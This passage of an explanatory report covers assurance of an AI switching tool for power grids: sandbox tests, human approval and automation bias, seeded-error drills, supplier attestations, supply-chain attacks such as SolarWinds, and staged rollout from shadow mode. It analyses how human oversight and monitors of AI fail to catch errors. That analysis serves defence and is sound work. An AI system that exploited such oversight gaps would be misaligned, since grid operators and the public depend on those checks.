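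For the switching tool, a sandbox test could show how the tool behaves when measurements are missing, or whether engineers can reconstruct a recommendation from the logs. Ofgem intends the sandbox to cover data pipelines and operational processes as well as the AI model, so the test could also reveal faults in how the tool connects to the company's other software. If the sandbox used a simulator that the supplier had not trained on, it could expose errors that the supplier's own tests missed.

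How much the test shows about the real grid will depend on the data and the simulator. Ofgem will allow synthetic data, which can include storms and multiple outages that are rare in the company's archive. But if the people who generate the data assume that every solar farm stays connected during a fault, the test will never include an event like Odessa. *Call for input AI Technical Sandbox*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, asks for representative energy system data and suggests compatibility with existing digital twins.

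Ofgem states that taking part in a round of tests does not mean that it has approved a tool, or that the tool complies with regulations or is suitable for deployment. Participants will have to document their test methods and results, including risks, but Ofgem will publish only aggregated and non-confidential lessons. Another company considering the same tool would therefore need the supplier's test record to find out which simulator the supplier used, how many demands the tool faced and how many of them had three lines out.

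## What does having a human in charge prove?

Tests, proofs and simulations all leave some chance that the switching tool will give a harmful recommendation. Companies often respond by saying that a person is in charge. That can describe several arrangements, some of which offer almost no protection.

### Approval, intervention and accountability

The arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, the breakers stay as they are until an operator confirms the action. TenneT's GridOptions tool offers only this mode, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls AI-assisted full human control. Under intervention, the AI acts unless somebody stops it, as with Swissgrid's Optimizer. Under accountability alone, a named person answers for the AI's decisions but may learn of them only afterwards.

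The software can be the same in all three cases. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an advisory tool built around an agent trained for fully autonomous control. The agent proposes actions, the operator looks at their predicted effects and confirms one, and the software applies it to the grid. The tool would be autonomous without the confirmation step, and close to autonomous if operators got into the habit of confirming everything.

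Holding a manager accountable gives them a reason to set up good checks, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will catch a particular mistake. The UK government gives the example of an operator who is formally responsible for network security but can't meaningfully scrutinise an AI that processes thousands of variables a second. The example comes from a deliberately extreme scenario in which the energy system largely runs itself, but a busy operator with a poor display could be in the same position today.

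### What an operator needs to catch a mistake

An operator who approves switching actions can stop a harmful one only under certain conditions:

- The display has to show the right information. In the three-line network, opening B–C makes the overload disappear, so a screen that showed only line flows would make the action look perfect. The operator also needs to see which towns would lose their supply after the next fault.
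- The operator needs enough time to read that information and find another action before the line overheats.
- The operator needs the skill to judge the action, and to solve the problem without the tool. This skill fades with disuse.
- The operator needs authority in practice. If the company asks for a written explanation of every rejection and none of any approval, operators will soon learn which is easier.
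- Something has to alert the operator that the AI may be wrong, and it has to come from outside the AI. A wrong line rating in the network model would appear on the operator's screen too.

Companies tend to document skill and authority in training records and job descriptions. The other conditions depend on screen layout and the pace of a shift, so an auditor has to watch people work to assess them.

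### The blackout of August 2003

A blackout unrelated to AI shows what happens when the information is missing. At 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and nothing on the operators' screens showed the failure. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although all were carrying less than their rated limits. The operators relied on alarms to learn of such events but received none.

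The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that several people knew part of what was going wrong. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had failed and restarted it, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. A neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had no alarm for it. The regional organisation that should have provided a second view of the grid had trouble with its own software for much of the afternoon.

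By about 3.46, when staff had begun to understand the danger, the only step that might have prevented the blackout was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did so. The wider cascade began shortly before 4.06 and lasted about seven minutes, and some 50 million people lost power.

For most of that hour and a half, operators could have corrected the problem if they had known about it, but once the cascade began, knowing would hardly have helped. Human oversight is therefore most useful against problems that operators can see and that develop over tens of minutes.

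The switching tool could also fail unnoticed, because an operator who sees no recommendation can't tell whether the grid is healthy or the tool has crashed. The company can reduce this risk by sending the tool a test overload with a known answer every few minutes and sounding an alarm if the answer doesn't come back. The alarm should run on a different computer.

### How many harmful recommendations get through?

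Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations and 10 of them are harmful. That rate is 100 times the one in the safety claim, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful recommendations lets one through. If the harmful ones look plausible and the reviewer catches only half, five get through.

Companies often estimate this by multiplying two averages. The tool is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, so a harmful action gets through on 0.1% of demands. The correct calculation is:

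P(harmful action gets through) = P(AI is wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

The last term is the rate at which the reviewer misses this particular AI's mistakes. It equals the reviewer's average miss rate only if the reviewer and the AI fail independently, and they often don't, because the same days are hard for both.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 demands come on ordinary days and 100 on difficult days, when three lines are out. The reviewer would miss 5% of mistakes on ordinary days and 55% on difficult ones, which averages 10% over all demands. The tool gives one harmful recommendation on the ordinary days and nine on the difficult ones. The reviewer would be expected to miss 1 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.55, or five of them. Multiplying the two averages gave a fifth of that number, even though both averages were accurate.

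Rare grid events are hard for people to handle. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) cites the Texas power outages of early 2021 as evidence of this, and argues that operators therefore need AI support. But the AI has also seen few such events, so an operator's judgment may be weakest when the AI most needs checking.

The reviewer will also reject some good advice. A reviewer who catches nine harmful recommendations but also rejects 5% of the 990 sound ones makes about 59 rejections, of which only 15% are justified. A reviewer who is wrong in most disagreements with the tool has good reason to disagree less often, and the catch rate will then fall.

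Improving the AI tool makes its remaining errors harder to catch, because operators see them less often. A tool that only just met the safety claim would give a harmful recommendation about every 500 days. If five shift teams shared the work, each would see one about every seven years. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a power-flow result is a different task, but the finding is a reason to doubt any catch rate that a company measures in tests where errors are frequent.

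### Automation bias

Automation bias has two forms. People can miss a problem that the machine did not flag, and they can follow its wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments on the screen showed that it was wrong.

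They were students, and the aid contained no AI, but professionals show the same tendency. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The assumption that a reviewer catches half of plausible errors is therefore not especially pessimistic.

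Other medical experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. (If doctors were wrong in 20% of cases without the software, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.) It also describes a strict measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where a person switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024) used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but the rate of automation bias was 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting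 errors larger.

The strict measure requires people to give an answer before they see the AI's. Control-room operators usually see the AI's recommendation first and have no earlier answer to defend, so the pathology figure may understate the problem for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A company therefore can't assume that a percentage measured in a hospital applies to its own control room. The variation also means that the company can reduce the bias, for example by showing operators the conditions in which the tool tends to fail.

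### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

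Across the experiments they analysed, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone where people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69% because people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. In another, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who are good at a task apparently also have a better sense of when to trust the AI.

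If the switching tool finds better switching actions than operators do, their rejections may make the average decision worse. But worse decisions on average don't necessarily make the grid less safe. An operator who rejects a sound switching action and pays a power station to change its output has wasted money without putting anyone in danger, yet an experiment would probably score this as an error. The meta-analysis is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer improves a system, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions a reviewer would stop.

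Experiments in control rooms are closer to the task, though scarcer. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), 47 participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had on-screen procedures, while the other also had an AI panel that gave the cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm, and the steps to take. The results suggested that the AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the plant's condition. This is encouraging about good advice, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison with deliberately wrong advice to learn whether operators would catch it.

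AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, works on this kind of joint decision-making. For an energy company, the most valuable result from such work would be the share of wrong recommendations that qualified grid operators reject in a realistic simulator with realistic workloads.

### The workload problem

Approval takes time, and control rooms are getting busier. The clearest published sign is the tenfold rise in balancing instructions in Britain's national control room. The UK government puts the total at over 200,000 but doesn't state the period it covers. That would average about one instruction every 13 seconds over a month, or one every two and a half minutes over a year.

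Staff can't have considered each instruction separately at the faster rate. The increase also began when the operator introduced software that sends instructions to many batteries and small generators at once, so part of it probably reflects automation rather than a tenfold rise in human decisions. The number of actions can therefore quickly outgrow the number of people available to review them. Transgrid, an Australian transmission company, expects that as its network becomes more complex, its operators will face fast-developing events more often and be under more pressure to make sense of abnormal situations quickly.

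Suppose each of the switching tool's demands takes four minutes to review properly. At 20 demands a day, reviews take 80 minutes, which a shift can manage if the demands don't all come at once. At the later version's 288 demands a day, they would take more than 19 hours, so the company would need someone reviewing almost around the clock. If it kept the approval step without adding staff, operators would have to review faster or stop reviewing.

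One remedy is to move reviews to a quieter time. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* points out that operators deal with most congestion in advance. An operator who reviews the next morning's plan at 3 p.m. has time to question it. The forecast may have changed by then, but operators need to review again only the actions that the change affects.

### Should AI make the decisions?

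Many in the energy industry want people to keep making the decisions. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants in the regulator's July 2026 exercise agreed that AI should support decisions, not make them. They also thought that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they can't explain or challenge it. These were the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy, and they concerned investment decisions, where a team may have months to examine the options. An operator with an overloaded line has minutes, so the principle is harder to follow in a control room.

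The argument for more autonomy starts from that shortage of time. In her interim plan of June 2026, Yu suggested that developers could create the "world's most experienced control room operator" by training AI on real grid operations and simulated extreme events, including the Iberian blackout. No person can gather that much experience in a career. Her suggestion depends on how well the simulator reproduces such events. She proposed autonomy only for certain functions, within defined parameters and safety frameworks, and warned that autonomy without suitable assurance introduces new risks.

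Yu's full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, followed on 8 September 2026. One of its four areas of recommendation is clear governance for increasing autonomy, so it treats greater autonomy as something to prepare for. It also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026). The government will respond as part of an AI strategy for energy, which McCluskey, the responsible minister, promised for next year in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*.

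Another of Yu's recommendations could change what an operator can check. Xinhua reports that the review recommends continuous assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions to guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. Under the N-1 rule, an operator can look at one line, ask what would happen without it and get a definite answer. If the software instead reports that an action raises the chance of a blackout in the next hour from 0.001% to 0.002%, the operator has no practical way to verify the figure without another program. Risk-based operation may well be cheaper and safer, but human approval would contribute less.

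Whether to remove the approval step depends largely on how many mistakes it catches. If operators stop 90% of harmful recommendations, removing the step lets ten times as many reach the next safeguard. If they stop half, the number only doubles, and faster action might compensate for the added risk. A company that doesn't know its operators' catch rate can't tell which case it is in. The UK government suggests a cautious approach, with staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. It also warns that operators' skills may erode as automation increases, so a company that plans to return control to people in an emergency has to keep testing whether they can still operate the system.

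### Evidence that oversight works

Harmful recommendations are too rare in ordinary operation to show how often the person in charge catches them, so the company has to create some. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals the test.

The safest place to test control-room operators with such seeded errors is a training simulator. The company could mix harmful recommendations that the tool gave in earlier tests with sound ones, and count how many of the harmful ones the operators reject. If they reject all 30, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that they would miss no more than about 10% of similar errors. If they reject 27, the upper limit on the miss rate at the same confidence level rises to 24%, so the true catch rate could be as low as 76%. Using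 crude, invented errors that anyone would notice would raise the catch rate without measuring how well operators catch the tool's real errors.

Operators in a simulator also know that someone is testing them. The company could make the drill more realistic by spreading a few errors over several long sessions, or by inserting them into next-day plans, where staff have time to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. An error in a live recommendation would be more realistic, but it could distract an operator from a real overload, and it would be dangerous if the operator approved it and the software failed to block the action.

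Override rates, meaning the share of recommendations that operators reject, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them harmful, and each rejects 10. One rejects nine harmful recommendations and one sound one, while the other rejects 10 sound ones and approves every harmful one. Both have an override rate of 1%. To tell them apart, engineers must recalculate the effects of both approved and rejected recommendations. This requires the records that, according to the expert Wilden quotes, most utilities lack. The records should also include how long each approval took. If reading the N-1 results takes a minute and operators typically approve a recommendation in four seconds, they aren't reading the results.

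Finally, the company should time how long operators take to respond fully to a bad recommendation. In the earlier example, the backup controller had to take over within five minutes of an overload starting. An operator would have the same five minutes to notice that the recommendation was harmful, reject it, choose another remedy and give the order. The company should run the exercise unannounced, at a busy hour with normal staffing. If half the shifts need eight minutes, the company can't count its operators as a safeguard against such overloads, even if they catch every seeded error in an afternoon planning session.

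## What can a buyer conclude from a supplier's statements?

The transmission company can test its own operators, but the supplier holds much of the evidence about the switching tool itself. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a paper from the British technology trade association techUK, says this is the usual position because most operators of critical infrastructure buy AI instead of building it. A buyer can read the manual and watch the tool's output, but it usually can't see the training data, the supplier's test cases or the model's weights (the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the output). If the supplier reports 30,000 simulated demands without a harmful recommendation, the company can't tell whether those demands were also in the training data.

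Ofgem accepts in its guidance that users may depend heavily on what AI developers tell them, but adds that no organisation can outsource responsibility for safety. The buyer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each document a supplier provides. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for views that closed in August, says one likely problem for the sector is the lack of a shared understanding of what evidence is sufficient.

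Participants at a workshop described in techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) said that buyers rarely request even a basic description of the model, largely because few procurement staff could interpret it. They also said that suppliers switch on AI features in products customers already have, sometimes without the customers' knowledge. These are impressions from one half-day event, but an energy company can easily ask its suppliers whether they have done this with its products. In its *Ofgem AI assurance call for input consultation response*, the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors also wants Ofgem to encourage companies to keep track of AI embedded in third-party tools.

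### What each document asserts

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's training, test results, intended uses and known limits. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software components in a product. A supplier attestation is a formal statement that a product or process meets certain requirements. In a self-attestation, the supplier vouches for itself. The table shows what usually applies to these and other documents, though contracts and national laws vary.

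| Document | What it asserts | Who checked it | Version and scope | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | Whatever the supplier chooses | Nobody outside the supplier | Often unstated | The buyer may sue for misrepresentation, but many contracts exclude sales claims |
| Model card | How the model was built and tested, and its limits | Usually only the developer | One model, ideally with a version number | Little happens unless the contract refers to it |
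| AI bill of materials | Which components the product contains | Usually only the supplier; scans can confirm some software | One release | The buyer may overlook a component with a known flaw |
| Self-attestation | The supplier follows stated practices | The supplier's own officer | The company or named products, at one date | Penalties can be heavy if the buyer is a government; otherwise they depend on the contract |
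| SOC 2 report | The supplier's controls are suitable and, in Type 2, worked over a period | An accounting firm | A named service | Regulators may discipline the firm |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's AI management system meets the standard | A certification body | The part of the company in the stated scope | The body can withdraw the certificate |
| Independent test report | How the product performed in stated tests | A laboratory | One version, on the laboratory's test cases | The laboratory may lose its accreditation or face a claim |

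Only the test report gives direct evidence of how often the tool is wrong. But the supplier usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so the company should ask whether the supplier could have withheld a bad result. A poor tool with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, and the supplier might show customers only the passing result.

A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects, but only security is required. One optional subject is whether the system processes data completely and accurately, so a supplier can have a clean SOC 2 report from an auditor who never considered whether the product's output was right.

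A bill of materials is most useful after someone finds a flaw in a common component, because a buyer can use it to quickly identify which of its products contain that component. CISA and its partners set the same minimum contents for AI as for other software, and point to a G7 group's work on possible additions. For the switching tool, the most useful additions would be the version of the trained model, the simulated grids used in training and any model from another company. Even a complete list is not evidence that the tool's recommendations are sound.

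### When an accurate statement misleads

A supplier's certificates, like the transmission company's own, cover only a particular scope and version. If the supplier updates the tool every month, a laboratory report from January is out of date by February. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the version without anyone at the transmission company installing anything.

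The supplier's figures may also come from other grids. Suppose ten customers have each used the tool for 3,000 demands. It was always right on nine of the grids, but gave three harmful recommendations on the tenth. The supplier can truthfully report a rate of one in 10,000 across all customers, which is the target in the safety claim. But on the tenth grid the tool was wrong once in 1,000 demands, and a new buyer cannot tell from the average whether its own grid resembles that one.

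Finally, a statement may cover only the supplier's own part of the product. A supplier might add another firm's general-purpose language model to read maintenance notes and list the lines that are out of service. If the model misreads a note, the tool will calculate its recommendation for the wrong grid. The supplier may have tested all its own code and still know little about how the other firm trained its model or when that firm will change it. SOC 2 allows a similar gap, because an auditor may leave out the companies that a supplier depends on, such as its cloud host, and assume that their controls work. The report has to list these assumptions and the controls that customers must operate themselves, so those pages deserve more attention than the auditor's opinion at the front.

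CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, argued in 2024 that buyers have to assess AI all the way down the supply chain, but that the complexity of these chains makes them hard to map. In February 2026, participants at an Ofgem lab on a generative AI system for organising old equipment records said that cloud-based language models, hosting services and other third-party components raised questions about assurance, security testing and where data is stored. They wanted clear and consistent supply-chain governance, although Ofgem published this as their view and not as its policy. A buyer can't inspect every layer, but it can ask whether the supplier fixes the version of any third-party model it uses and what it retests before moving to a new version.

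### Genuine updates with malicious code

A supplier's statement about a software update can be true without establishing that the update is safe, as the SolarWinds attack shows. SolarWinds, a US company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed. A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of the signing key and has not been altered since it was signed. Both were true of these updates, because the attackers inserted the code before SolarWinds signed them. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. NERC later reported that about a quarter of the electric utilities that share data with it had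 installed the affected software.

The attackers had broken into the system that turned SolarWinds' source code into a finished program. Their program swapped one file during that process and then put the original back, so developers who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a week would also have found nothing wrong.

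A malicious update to the switching tool could likewise pass both a signature check and a test on 30,000 demands. Limiting the tool's connections would give better protection, because the code in Orion had to contact the attackers' servers for instructions. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous internet access. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. These limits work even if the supplier's statements are wrong, but they wouldn't stop code written to act by itself on a set date.

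### False and hollow reports

Some statements are untrue. In 2025 MORSECORP, a contractor to the US Army and Air Force, agreed to pay $4.6 million over false claims about its cybersecurity and admitted the underlying facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company had given itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside audit put the score at −142 and found that 78% of the required security measures were missing, but MORSECORP kept reporting 104, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The settlement mentions no breach, so a customer who judged the company by its incident record would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The case began when MORSECORP's head of security sued.

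An outside auditor's name should make such a gap less likely, but a 2026 dispute concerned whether auditors had done their work. Delve, an American startup, helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. An anonymous article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the company of inventing evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes an allegation that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Auditors reuse standard wording, so similarity does not prove fraud, but identical test results for different companies would be hard to explain. According to TechInformed, Delve denied issuing fake reports and said that only independent licensed auditors issue the final ones. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have ruled on the allegations.

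LiteLLM, whose open-source software connects applications to language models from different firms, had reportedly used Delve. It advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that in March 2026 attackers got malware into LiteLLM that stole login details from its users' systems. PyPI, the public index that distributes the software, explains in its *Incident Report LiteLLM Telnyx Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that such attacks spread when attackers use login keys stolen from one developer to compromise the next project. A buyer would have been wrong to treat LiteLLM's report and certification as evidence that a particular release was safe, even if both were accurate. The attack doesn't show that they were false, since a well-run company can also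 lose a key.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that rely on a flawed report may be left with the liability. Some checks take less than an hour. The buyer can ask the accounting firm to confirm that it issued the report, look up the firm's licence, and read which controls the auditor tested and which failed.

### The US attestation form

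After the SolarWinds breach, the US government tried to get better statements from its software suppliers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), NIST wrote a framework for secure software development, and the White House budget office (OMB) then told agencies to obtain attestations that suppliers followed NIST's guidance. In March 2024, the government approved a common form on which a senior officer of the supplier attested to practices such as protecting the systems that build the software and tracking where its components came from. Nobody outside the supplier had to check the answers, though a knowingly false one could be a crime.

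OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), wrote that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must now keep a full inventory of its software and hardware and set assurance requirements that match its own risks. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide a bill of materials on request. For cloud products, Vought says the bill should describe the running system.

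Not everyone in the industry welcomed the change. Writing for the industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner says its members had not found the form especially burdensome. Their main concern was that it covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects separate agency rules to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

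Vought has a good point about the form's limits. The form covered the supplier's development practices, so even a truthful answer could not establish that a particular update was clean. A single form for all software also could not cover whether a switching tool respects voltage limits. But his memo cites no evidence that agencies will do better on their own, and a small agency may have nobody who can write good requirements. The form at least set a minimum and gave investigators a signed statement to compare with the facts, as MORSECORP's score did.

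The change matters less to most energy companies, because the requirement covered only purchases by federal agencies. A few of those agencies run grids, such as the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest. Energy companies can still ask a supplier for its form, but suppliers now have less reason to keep one up to date. The supply-chain rules that bind US grid operators are separate from this policy.

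### Contract terms that make a statement stronger

A supplier's statement is stronger evidence if the buyer can check it, or if the supplier would lose something by getting it wrong. The transmission company can obtain both through its contract:

- With test access, it can run its own archived demands through each new version before operators use it.
- With advance notice of model changes, including changes to another firm's model inside the product, it knows when its earlier results no longer apply.
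- With audit rights, it or an agreed third party can inspect the supplier's test records, including the failed tests.
- With incident disclosure, it learns about harmful recommendations on other customers' grids.
- With liability, the supplier pays part of the cost if a statement proves false.

CISA and its partners recommend several such terms. They want suppliers to disclose any sign that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which goes further than the usual duty to report security flaws. They also advise owners to keep control over when AI features are on, so that an update can't add AI to an ordinary program unnoticed.

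The company learns the most from testing on its own data. If its grid is like the tenth one in the earlier example, a test on 3,000 archived demands will very probably reveal the problem. The test takes about a day, so the company can repeat it for every monthly update. It should keep the demands secret, because a supplier that had them could train the model on them.

If a supplier has a duty to disclose serious faults, a year without a warning is stronger evidence that it has found none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier finds a serious fault in a given year, and that without the duty it would disclose 30% of such faults. After a year without a warning, there is still a 7% chance that it has found a fault and not disclosed it. If the duty raises disclosure to 90%, that chance falls to about 1%. The duty doesn't reveal faults that the supplier hasn't found, so it can't replace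 testing.

A supplier's liability is often weaker than it looks, because contracts commonly cap it at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a supplier that charges £200,000 a year risks only about that sum, even if its tool helps cause a blackout that costs tens of millions. A supplier risks more by making false statements to the US government, because the law under which MORSECORP settled lets the government recover three times its losses and rewards insiders who bring a case. The same signed statement is therefore better evidence when a government receives it than when a private company does. techUK's workshop found that liability for AI remains almost entirely unresolved, and that buyers lack the bargaining power to demand better disclosure. A small network company may have to negotiate jointly with others to get any of these terms.

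### Secrecy and repeated audits

Suppliers have reasons to withhold some evidence. Model weights and training data may be their most valuable property, and test records can contain confidential information about other customers' grids. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes that suppliers gather their evidence in a single document, called a system card, but acknowledges that they may be reluctant to share everything relevant.

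The buyer can avoid much of this conflict by testing the tool's behaviour, because counting harmful recommendations doesn't require the weights. But the buyer shouldn't send the supplier its whole network model just to run a test, since CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and similar engineering data are highly valuable to attackers. The supplier could instead install a locked copy of the tool on the buyer's computers, or both could use a laboratory they trust.

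Repeated audits are also costly. If ten network companies each spend 15 days checking the same tool, the audits take 150 days in total. If 10 of each company's 15 days cover matters that are the same for everyone, such as how the supplier protects its build system, sharing that part would cut the total to 60 days. Buckley similarly argues that reusable evidence can cut cost and duplication for both buyers and suppliers. techUK represents technology companies, which would benefit from fewer audits, but buyers would save too.

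Sharing an audit also removes some chances to catch an error. If ten independent auditors each have a 50% chance of noticing a false statement, at least one almost certainly will, though the other buyers benefit only if somebody tells them. A single shared auditor has only a 50% chance. The buyers should therefore spend part of the 90 days they save on a deeper shared audit, and choose the auditor themselves.

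The buyers can share only some of the evidence. A bill of materials, the supplier's security practices and results on standard test grids are the same for every customer, but the tool's performance depends on each company's network, line ratings and operators. Shared results also become outdated when the supplier changes the model, which is why Buckley wants the industry to move from one-off assessments to continuous monitoring. Ten buyers who split the cost could afford to repeat the standard tests at every monthly update, while each tested the new version on its own archive before using it in the control room.

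## What can be learned once the system is in use?

Even a buyer with good test results and an honest supplier doesn't yet know how the tool will perform with its own grid and operators. Companies usually find out in stages. They run the tool in shadow mode, then let it advise operators, then let it carry out a few kinds of action by itself, and finally widen its authority.

### From shadow mode to wider authority

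Shadow mode, which uses live data but has no effect on the grid, exposes faults that don't show up in archived data, such as late measurements, crashes, and answers that take two minutes instead of 30 seconds. After 90 days at 20 demands a day, engineers have 1,800 recommendations to recalculate. If none is harmful, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful recommendations at one in 600, far above the one in 10,000 in the safety claim.

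Shadow mode doesn't show how the grid would respond to the tool. Suppose the tool recommends opening B–C in the three-line network, but the operator pays a power station at B to produce more. The meters record the effect of the operator's choice, and nobody can measure what opening the line would have done. The next demand also comes from the grid as the operator left it. If the tool would have opened three lines in one afternoon, it is never tested on the grid with the first two already open.

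*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests filling this gap with a digital twin or similar model, in a passage about communication networks. The model predicts a cost C for each action in the current state s, and engineers track the difference:

C(s, tool's action) − C(s, action actually taken)

If actions are compared by the load on the busiest line, and the model predicts 88% after the tool's action and 92% after the operator's, the score is −4 points. The text recommends staying in shadow mode until this score is stable across different conditions. But a tool that is always four points worse than the operators also has a stable score, so the company also needs to set a limit on the score. Engineers can check only the predicted load after the operator's action against a meter.

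*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) takes this limit into account. It describes software that recommends how many resources language-model agents may use. The shadow logs showed that the recommendations stayed within set bounds, but the paper does not estimate savings because nobody had carried out the recommendations. A replay of old records gave more information, showing that the software met its overall limits while giving coding tasks too few resources. Similarly, the switching tool could meet its average target and still fail on days with three lines out.

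Once operators start following the tool's advice, meters record the results and researchers can observe how operators cope with the tool. TenneT expected that a new set of switching strategies every day could overload its operators, who have to understand each unfamiliar strategy before using it. *GridOptions tool* explains that the first version therefore used a fixed shortlist, which staff would update perhaps once a month after evaluating new strategies with the operators. The strategies are based on forecasts, and the paper lists checking them afterwards against real grid data as a future improvement. *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool*, a study of all the users of such a tool, found high scores on almost all its measures, which included trust and workload. High trust is only welcome if the recommendations are good, which the scores can't establish. Operators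 also tend to carry out the recommendations that look right to them, so the meters provide little evidence about the ones they reject.

Limited authority might mean that the tool can operate ten specific switches by itself, but only on ordinary days. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) proposes a gradual handover in which an existing controller stays in place and a learning program takes over in more situations as it outperforms that controller. The paper calls this training in shadow mode, although the program's actions affect the system, so a buyer should ask what a supplier means by the term. At 288 demands a day, the later version of the switching tool would receive 8,640 demands in 30 days. But demands five minutes apart are far from independent, and all of these would come from ordinary days. A month without failures would support further use of the same ten switches, but not use with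 three lines out of service.

When a system is deployed in stages, each stage only has to justify the next one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. Test flights can't show that a new type of aircraft will never fail in service, but together with other assurance evidence they can justify operating a small fleet for the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify operating a larger fleet for the next six.

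The company should decide in advance what result would stop the expansion. Steiner recounts that teams at Swissgrid decided at a joint meeting to "simply give it a try", aiming to make the Optimizer's usage rate as high as possible. A high usage rate would show that people accept the tool, but people can also accept a harmful tool.

### Drift

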